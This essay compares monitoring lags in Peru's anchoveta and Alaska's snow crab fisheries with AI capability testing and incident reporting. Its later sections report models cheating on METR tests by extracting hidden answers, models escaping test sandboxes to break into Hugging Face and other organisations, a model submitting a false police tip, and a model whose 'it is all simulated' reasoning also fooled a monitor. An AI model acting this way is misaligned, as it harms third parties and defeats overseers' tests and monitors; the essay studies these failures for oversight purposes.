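On 1 June 2023 the ministry announced that the year's first season would begin with seven days of exploratory fishing and continue only if the results were good. Boats went out on 3 June, and in the first three days they caught small fish, many of them juveniles, according to AgNavigator's *Marine ingredients organization IFFO calls Peru’s decision to cancel the critical first* (2023). The ministry then cancelled the season and withdrew a quota of 1.091 million tonnes. World Fishing (2023) dates the last exploratory catches to 7 June, and the cancellation was public by 12 June. SeafoodSource's *Peru ends North-Central anchovy season after lengthy pause* (2026)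 estimates that the cancellation cost Peru more than $1.4 billion in exports.

The next season also ended early, with a quarter of the quota uncaught. Quotas then rose to 2.51 million tonnes in late 2024 and 3 million in the first season of 2025, which WeAreAquaculture's *Peru's anchovy quota has been announced* (2026) describes as the highest since 2018. In the season that closed on 1 February 2026, boats caught almost 98 percent of their quota. Sparing the fish in 2023 probably helped the stock recover. But the El Niño of 2023–24 had also ended, and without a comparable stock that stayed open to fishing, we can't tell how much each contributed.

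Warm water returned in 2026. The ministry set a first-season quota of 1.91 million tonnes, and boats started fishing in early April. The ministry halted fishing for ten days from 24 April because many of the fish were undersized. Figures in WeAreAquaculture's *The first anchovy fishing season 2026 in north-central Peru has been suspended* (2026) imply that juveniles made up 38 percent of the catch by weight up to 26 April. The ministry said this was not critical, since many young fish also mean the stock has bred well.

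Fishing resumed on 7 May, and the next day juveniles were over 60 percent of the catch. IMARPE's *Persistencia de zonas de incidencia de juveniles* (2026) analysed hauls made up to 2 p.m. on 9 May and advised, the same day, closing a coastal strip 30 nautical miles wide for at least 15 days because the first halt had not been enough. The ministry suspended the season in early June and ended it on 21 August, three days after another survey with the fleet's help. Boats had caught 471,000 tonnes, a quarter of the quota, and more than nine-tenths of that catch was taken by 26 April.

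By 7 October the anchoveta stock was about 5.12 million tonnes, 28 percent less than in the southern summer at the start of the year (Peláez, *Produce descarta segunda temporada de anchoveta*, 2026). Juveniles were 79 percent of the fish by number. The ministry refused to open a second season, and the industry association has warned of a standstill until 2027 (Gestión, *Produce descarta segunda temporada de pesca de anchoveta*, 2026).

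The stock must have weighed about 7.1 million tonnes in the summer, so it lost 2 million. Boats took less than a quarter of that loss, so the ministry would still have seen most of the decline if it had banned fishing from January. Some of the apparent loss may be fish that the survey missed, because the warm water had driven the shoals south, deeper and closer to shore.

### Faults in the Peruvian system

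The local closures appear to increase the catch of the young fish they are meant to protect. Englander compared areas where juveniles were equally common, according to detailed data from fishing companies, but where crews had by chance reported different percentages. Officials saw only the crews' reports, so they closed some areas and left similar ones open. Boats caught fewer juveniles inside the closed areas during the bans, but they caught more before and after each ban, and just outside its borders. The total juvenile catch rose by 48 percent.

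This seems to happen because a closure reveals to every captain where the anchoveta are. On a given day in the season, the chance that any boat catches anchoveta in a particular square of sea about 11 km across is 0.5 percent, but it rises to 31 percent if a boat caught some there the day before. Boats that had not fished in an area the day before a closure raised their juvenile catch by 87 percent, while boats that had fished there, and so learned nothing new, did not raise theirs. *A Comment on "Information and Spillovers from Targeting Policy"* (Bernardi, Zeller and Rotich, 2024) reproduced the analysis from the published data and code.

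The ministry has claimed the opposite, estimating that 150 closures in one season of 2015 saved 206,000 tonnes of juveniles (Towers, 2015, *Temporary Fishing Closures Saved 206,000 tonnes of Juvenile Anchovy*). Those closures came before crews had to report each haul electronically, so Englander's result does not directly refute the figure. But if officials counted only the juveniles spared inside the closed areas, they left out the extra juveniles caught around those areas.

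Misreporting is an older problem. Until 2016 Peru punished boats that landed more than 10 percent juveniles, and crews dumped young fish at sea to avoid the penalty, which hid the true catch from IMARPE. The ministry now relies on penalty-free reporting and says this encourages honesty. Reporting has probably improved, but Englander still had to correct the crews' percentages using independent inspectors' figures, and a crew that wants to keep fishing a good spot has a reason to underreport juveniles.

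Officials also use their discretion to leave many areas open. Strictly applying the 10 percent threshold would have closed 69 percent of the areas that Englander identified as candidates, but officials closed 19 percent. A tax on juvenile catch would give crews a reason to avoid young fish without revealing where the shoals are, but the industry opposes it.

There is less evidence that pressure has distorted the science itself. The government removed IMARPE's general manager a few days after confirming the 2023 cancellation, according to Undercurrent News' *Peru dismisses institute chief* (2023). The timing is worrying, though it does not establish a motive. Pressure can also help protect the fish. In February 2023 fishers' unions marched to the ministry to protest about bycatch. Two days later the ministry ordered the season closed, citing IMARPE's advice that the anchoveta were getting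 ready to spawn.

### How most of the snow crab disappeared between surveys

US scientists count snow crab each summer by towing a net along the bottom of the eastern Bering Sea at fixed stations. Managers use the results to set catch limits for a season that opens in mid-October, so the data are normally about three months old when fishing starts. *The collapse of eastern Bering Sea snow crab* (Szuwalski, Aydin and colleagues, 2023) calls Alaska's fisheries management some of the most effective in the world.

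In 2018 the number of snow crabs was at a record high, and managers expected the largest catches in decades. The 2019 survey found that the largest group of young crabs ever recorded had shrunk by about half. The 2020 survey was cancelled because of the pandemic. In 2021 scientists found fewer crabs than in any survey since 1975. More than 10 billion had disappeared, around 90 percent of the population according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Ten Billion Snow Crabs Disappeared Off the Coast of Alaska*.

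Boats still fished in the winter of 2021–22. In October 2022 managers closed the fishery for the first time, and they kept it closed the following season. The monitoring lag was two years if it began with the losses seen in 2019. The decision lag, from the 2021 survey to the closure, added more than a year, so the missing survey explains only part of the delay.

### Why scientists blame starvation

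Szuwalski and colleagues, who work for the federal agency that assesses the stock, first checked whether the crabs had moved. Surveys farther north did not find enough crabs of the right size, and Russian scientists reported falling catch rates on their side of the border. The deeper continental slope has less than a tenth as much habitat as the shelf, and although boats did well there in 2021, their catch rate in 2022 was the lowest on record. The count of the similar Tanner crab went up, so the survey net was still working.

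The team then used changes in the number and size of crabs in the surveys to estimate how many male crabs had died each year. It compared those estimates with possible causes of death from 1990 to 2019. Deaths among both immature and mature crabs rose with temperature and were also linked to crowding by mature crabs. The statistical models accounted for about 78 percent of the variation in deaths among immature crabs and 71 percent among mature ones.

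Many people suspected trawlers, but they seem unlikely to have suddenly killed billions of crabs. Their recorded bycatch of snow crab had been several times higher in earlier years, when few crabs died. Those records leave out crabs that nets crush on the seabed, but trawling had been fairly steady for 20 years, and the largest group of young crabs on record had grown up under it for about eight.

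Heat alone should not have killed the crabs, since snow crabs can function in water up to 12°C in the laboratory. But they need more food in warmer water, nearly twice as much at 3°C as at 0°C, and young crabs experienced about that much warming from 2017 to 2018. With so many crabs alive, the population needed four times as much energy in 2018 as in 2017, and twice the previous record. The crabs were also crowded into an unusually small area. A crab with a shell 75 mm wide weighed 156 grams on average in 2018, about 25 grams less than a crab of that size the year before.

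No one observed the crabs starving, and 30 years of data is not much for separating causes that often change together. The thin crabs are the most persuasive evidence of starvation, because thinness is a direct sign of hunger and does not depend on the mortality model.

To test whether the deaths could have been predicted, the team removed the last one to three years of data and tried to predict the deaths in those years. With data up to 2016, the models predicted an increase in deaths, but a much smaller one than occurred. This test was easier than real forecasting because the models used the actual temperatures of the years to be predicted, while a manager in 2016 would have had to predict the heatwave as well.

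The snow crab stock has not recovered. Alaska News' *The snow crab limit is going up. There aren't more crab* (2026), an AI-drafted and human-reviewed summary of the 2026 assessment, reports that the total weight of the large males that boats want fell 29 percent in that year's survey. Projections put recovery around 2029 or 2030, unless there is another die-off. The fishery has reopened, with a state quota of 9.3 million pounds last season. For the next season, assessors proposed a 13 percent increase in the federal ceiling, which is higher than the state quota. The whole increase came from cutting the deduction for scientific uncertainty from 40 percent to 20. That cut alone would have raised the ceiling by a third, so the estimate before the deduction must have fallen by about 15 percent. Reuther (2026), in *Bering Sea crabbers buoyed by increased catch limits this season*, reported on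 9 October that catch limits had gone up for the season due to open on 15 October.

### What faster measurement can and cannot do

| | Anchoveta | Snow crab |
|---|---|---|
| Time between main surveys | About six months | One year, but two from 2019 to 2021 |
| Time from data to an ordinary season | About three weeks (2024) | About three months |
| Time from decisive data to a closure | Five days or less (June 2023) | More than a year (2021 to October 2022) |
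| Speed of a recent decline | 28% in about seven months | About 90% in three years |

The number of crabs fell 90 percent in three years, halving about every 11 months. In an ordinary year, the survey behind a quota is up to 15 months old before the next one replaces it. By the lag formula, a stock falling that fast would then be at 39 percent of its measured size. Without the 2020 survey, the data could be 27 months old and the stock at 18 percent. On Peru's schedule, the oldest survey data would be about seven months old, and the stock would still be at 64 percent. Annual surveys are therefore too infrequent for a decline like this one, even when none is cancelled.

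More frequent surveys would have protected the survivors from fishing. If a fixed quota takes 5 percent of a stock and 90 percent of the stock then dies, the same quota takes half of what remains. Peru is good at avoiding this error, and its rapid halts to fishing in 2026 left three-quarters of the quota uncaught.

Closing the snow crab fishery as soon as the heatwave began would have prevented very few of the 10 billion deaths, because managers could not cool the water or feed the crabs. Last season's quota was about 4,200 tonnes. Even if boats had caught ten times that much in a year, and every crab had weighed only 156 grams, far less than the large males they actually keep, the catch would have been about 270 million crabs, less than 3 percent of the number that disappeared.

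Crowding made the die-off worse, so managers might have limited it by letting boats catch more crabs beforehand, which would have left more food for the rest. But boats take large males, and most of the lost crabs were too small to sell. Raising the quota on a forecast of warm water would also have done serious damage if the forecast was wrong. Szuwalski and colleagues mention heavier fishing of declining stocks as a counter-intuitive result of building climate into management targets, but leave open how to do it.

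Earlier knowledge would have been more useful on land. In the 2020–21 season, 59 boats brought $227 million into fishing communities, and some of these, such as Saint Paul Island, depend heavily on crab. Federal disaster aid can take years to arrive. A survey in 2020 could have given crews and towns up to a year's extra notice to apply for aid, put off buying boats or gear, and look for other species to catch.

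## Testing AI models as their abilities grow

AI models' abilities are changing faster than the snow crab population did when it was halving every 11 months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in January 2026 that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every three months since 2024. Testers need weeks to run a test and often months to build one, so a test can be too easy by the time it is ready.

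### From task design to published result

Testers evaluate a model's capabilities by designing tasks, timing skilled people on them, getting the best performance they can out of the model, and then checking and publishing the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these steps for a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check whether the model succeeded.

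Designing test tasks is slow. The AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK government, took five months to design, build and secure its hardest simulated company network for hacking tests, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). METR published its first task set in March 2025 and a larger one ten months later. METR (2026) added 73 tasks for the new set, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, models could cheat easily or the scoring was faulty.

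METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the model. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (times of 4 and 9 hours give 6 hours, the square root of 4 × 9). The professionals are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone already working on such a project. Timing a person takes at least as long as the task, and in January 2026 METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the rest. Human times are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, and this uncertainty matters most when measuring the newest models.

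Testers then connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. They adjust the scaffold using a small practice set of tasks. If they do this badly, the model will look weaker than it is. On the main set, METR launches six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. These could finish in a day, but systems break and some tasks need repair. Reviewers also have to check the attempts for cheating. The whole process, from setting up access to a final figure, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

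Publishing the results adds more time. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published its findings on 1 December, 18 days after testing ended. OpenAI launched the model in the meantime.

### METR's time horizon

METR uses its results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human time, that the model should complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

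*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With *b* = 1, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones.

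The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also averages over uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

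When METR first published the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The larger task set gave the same long-run figure but faster recent growth:

| Models released | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
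| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the faster growth comes from the choice of tasks. The new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered the estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, which makes the line between them steeper. These revisions are larger than the typical revision of a factor of 1.40 that Edgar and colleagues found in stock assessments. In March 2026 METR also corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements, so the 89-day figure is approximate.

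Other measures also suggest doubling times of a few months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives two to six months for science questions, mathematics contests and software. In November 2025 the UK institute estimated that the horizon for cybersecurity tasks doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

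When abilities grow this fast, models soon exceed what a test can measure. METR first published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, and in January it put the figure at 320 minutes. At a doubling time of 89 days, the best models would go from 320 minutes to 16 hours in about 140 days. On 8 May 2026, 140 days after publishing that first figure, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The exact match in days is a coincidence, but the trend did imply growth at about this speed.

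Longer tasks would let the test measure longer horizons, but timing people on them is slow. If the horizon keeps doubling every 89 days, it will be 17 times as long after a year, and a test that now needs 16-hour tasks will need tasks of about 275 hours. One person would take about seven working weeks to attempt such a task, and in that time the horizon would grow by another 45 percent. METR can use estimated times instead, but that makes the scale less certain.

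### The test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

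The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Counting cheating as success probably overstates the model's ability, while counting it as failure may understate that ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

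METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. Other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, so METR concluded that it could not fully automate AI research. That was a reasonable judgement, but one of the main reasons to test a model is to find out whether it breaks from the trend, and the trend itself can't show that. Relying on OpenAI's scores also made the outside check depend partly on the company that made the model.

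OpenAI had to approve the published report under a confidentiality agreement. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

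### The UK's cyber ranges and saturation

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to hack. The AI Security Institute builds most of its ranges as a chain of steps that starts after the attacker has got into the network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*.

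In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May it had completed both ranges the institute then used, according to The Decoder. The institute's shorter cyber tasks had also become too easy to give reliable estimates for the newest models.

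The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

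The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching for intruders and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company with alert defenders would probably be harder to break into. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested without safeguards or defenders, so their absence can't explain why it failed where its successors succeeded.

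A test is saturated when every new model passes it, so its score can no longer show how much stronger the next model is. The closest parallel in fisheries seems to be a hyperstable catch rate, which stays high while the fish population falls. Saturation is easier to detect, because testers can see that a score has reached its maximum.

A pass-or-fail test also can't distinguish between models that fail, since one that narrowly misses gets the same result as one that barely gets started. It separates models only within a narrow range of ability, and OpenAI's models moved through that range between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Counting completed steps, as the institute did for The Last Ones, widens the range.

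Testers can also record how long a success took and how much it cost, which can show improvement even between models with perfect scores. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores on the Zero Energy range, but the median run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tests with several levels of difficulty stay useful for longer as models improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of easy hacking challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent. On hard challenges, the share rose from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any at the "elite" level, so the test could still measure further improvement. The levels are an imperfect measure of difficulty, however, because both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

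Faulty questions can make a test look saturated when it isn't, or hide a model's real limit. If the questions that models still get wrong have no right answer, scores may level off even though models are still improving. In a review cited by Stanford HAI (2026), a university research institute, between 2 and 42 percent of the questions in widely used tests were invalid. The research group Epoch AI judged four tests in October 2026 and found three flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

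### The strain on testers and on yearly reports

In July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, testers described their working conditions in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often had to share a single connection with capped use, which prevented large tests. Companies give this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies.

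Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said clients had asked for a test in which models must exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone ran the test. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but could put real systems at risk.

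Governments' main summary of the evidence has also had to come out more often. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. Its writers added an interim update that October because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best models' time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 percent at the start of the year to 25 percent.

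Bengio and colleagues also noticed how quickly people got used to this progress, which they argued makes it hard to judge accurately how fast capabilities are growing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new at the start of the year and unremarkable by October. Abilities that would have been startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates". Like Pauly's essay on fish stocks, this is an observation by experienced people, not a study. Test scores are a written record that can correct people's memories, but only while the tests can still measure growth.

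### Evidence that testers can keep up

Software can take over much of the work of running a test. METR already uses language models to flag possible cheating. The AI Security Institute has released a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, which saves computing power for the questions that are still uncertain. These tools help most when testers have only a few days with a model. They do little to speed up the work of building harder test networks or timing people on long tasks.

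Testers can also keep up by using smooth trends to predict roughly what the next model will do. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. A line with that slope, starting from the 137 points of OpenAI's o1-mini, reaches 166 in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher.

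But a smooth average can hide a jump in the ability that matters most. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the UK institute's earlier trend lines for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy gave no sign that its successor would succeed every time.

In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, Google DeepMind reported a steady rise in its internal capability index and no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some of the research was becoming automated, but people remained involved. On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

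METR reached a different result at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The two findings concern different companies, so both may be right.

Steady growth can also be fast. Epoch AI's index rose in a straight line over much of the period in which METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, doubled every few months. If DeepMind is right, testers can plan for a known rate, but they still have to keep up with it.

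### The lag formula with current figures

The table applies the lag formula, 2^(*L*/*T*), to the time horizon, where *T* is the horizon's doubling time. The last column shows the results if the doubling time had halved since METR's January estimate, as METR's finding at Anthropic might suggest.

| Lag | *T* = 196 days | *T* = 89 days | *T* = 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (running a METR test) | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
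| Five months (building Zero Energy) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| One year (a yearly report) | 3.6 | 17 | 280 |

Cutting a two-week test to one week would help little, even at the fastest rate of AI progress. Building tests sooner, or acting on their results sooner, would help much more.

Designers can also build tests for future models. Suppose that a cyber range takes five months to build and should stay useful for a year after that. If the time horizon of models doubles every 4.7 months, the range has to challenge models with 12 times the current horizon. At the UK institute's earlier estimate of eight months, a factor of about 4 would seem to be enough. If the faster rate held, models would outgrow a range designed around the earlier estimate about five months after it opened.

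The formula also assumes that the starting measurement is right. Faster testing could not have settled how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, because the uncertainty was about how to score its cheating. A single doubling time ignores differences between fields, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into more danger.

The formula treats growth as continuous, but the public gets new abilities only when a company releases a model. A company that tests a model before release can find a dangerous ability before outsiders can use it. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, according to SiliconANGLE.

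That one-day delay excludes the time between the model gaining the ability in training and OpenAI recognising it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in July that release is no longer the threshold that matters, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. If so, outside testers would need access during training, which only the developer can give. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes looking beyond test scores to a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

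## Detecting and reporting AI incidents

The lag between an AI incident and its correction is the time it takes to detect the incident, understand it, disclose it, and change a practice in response. Detecting and understanding the incident make up the monitoring lag, while disclosing it and changing the practice make up the decision lag. Companies sometimes change a practice before they tell anyone why.

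In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed that models under test had acted on real websites or computer systems. The companies published enough dates to measure many of the delays in detecting and reporting these incidents.

### The false police tip

In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026).

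The model submitted the tip on 18 July. By the police department's account, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the department on 7 October. Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days later. Detection therefore took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and Anthropic's notification. The department called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, though by its own dates the delay was closer to three months.

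Anthropic had started searching its test records only five days after the tip. It began with cybersecurity tests, then moved to other tests with internet access, and at first looked only for serious break-ins (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Searching for the worst cases first was sensible, but it delayed finding the milder ones. The police would have struggled to find this incident themselves, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty and nothing in the message indicated that a machine had written it.

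### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and it stopped running them the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

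That review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did). Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

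Hugging Face, the victim of an attack by OpenAI's models, raised the alarm before OpenAI did. OpenAI says its models had access to the internet from 8 July. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, without knowing which model was behind the attack, and that OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later. There were earlier signs in OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage of an internal system in early July.

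| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to public disclosure | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 72 days | 11 days | Anthropic's widened search |
| Three Claude break-ins | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth Claude break-in | 6 to 8 months | 1 to 6 weeks | Preparing for METR's investigation |
| Hugging Face breach | 8 days at most, by the victim | 5 days from the victim's announcement to OpenAI's | Hugging Face's own security |

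In all three Anthropic rows, detection took much longer than disclosure. Routine monitoring found none of these incidents. Once Anthropic started looking for break-ins, it found three in one day.

Anthropic also learned less from the January incident because of the long delay in finding it. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by September Anthropic had studied it less closely than the other incidents, partly because it had trained that older model quite differently. At the recent rate METR measured, the best models' time horizon grows about fourfold in six months, so an incident found that late is mostly evidence about a model its developer has already replaced.

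### First explanations

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents before it understood them. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended). The models had apparently believed their prompts, which told them they were in a simulation. On 9 September, 47 days after finding the incidents, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had been biased towards interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm.

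Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the models from chosen points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence available to them. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems had installed it. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

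In July, Anthropic observed that its newest model, an internal research version, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. The company cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. A second result undermined that suggestion, because the same model carried on attacking in most of the reruns.

OpenAI revised its account in the same direction. It first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but both first explanations were more reassuring than the later ones, much as the first estimate of a fish stock's size in the latest year tends to be too high.

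Anthropic says its early overconfidence came partly from wanting to disclose quickly. Publishing early was still the better choice, because the affected organisations needed to know and the most urgent measure, stopping the tests, did not depend on why the models had behaved as they did. Other measures depend on the cause. If the only fault is an open connection, closing it is enough, but if the model also behaves recklessly, the developer has to change how the model is trained.

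The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later.

### Why routine monitoring missed them

Both companies had software that could have caught most of this behaviour, but they had switched it off for these tests so that it would not hide what the models could do. Anthropic later found that the cybersecurity filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. OpenAI likewise concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. Much of the detection lag therefore came from where the companies chose to monitor,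 which is relatively easy to change.

Anthropic changed its monitoring within about five weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a filter that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It detects the behaviour it recognises within moments instead of months.

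It would probably not have caught the false tip, since Anthropic had deliberately given that model internet access. By October the company had built more tools that blocked every case in its new report. That is a weak test, because the developers already knew those cases and the next incident may look different.

Monitors can also make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, looking for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. Running such a monitor more often would not fix this. A monitor that checks what the model connected to is more likely to catch such an incident, because it does not rely on the model's account.

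### When the legal clocks start

The main laws on reporting AI incidents set short deadlines, but the fixed ones begin only when the developer knows about the incident.

| Rule | Time allowed | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred |
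| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

These reporting deadlines would have made little difference to the false tip. If the 72-hour rule had covered it, Anthropic would have had to report it by 1 October instead of 7 October, cutting the 81 days by 6. Reporting it on discovery would have cut them by 9. For the January break-in, no deadline counted from discovery would have started running before August.

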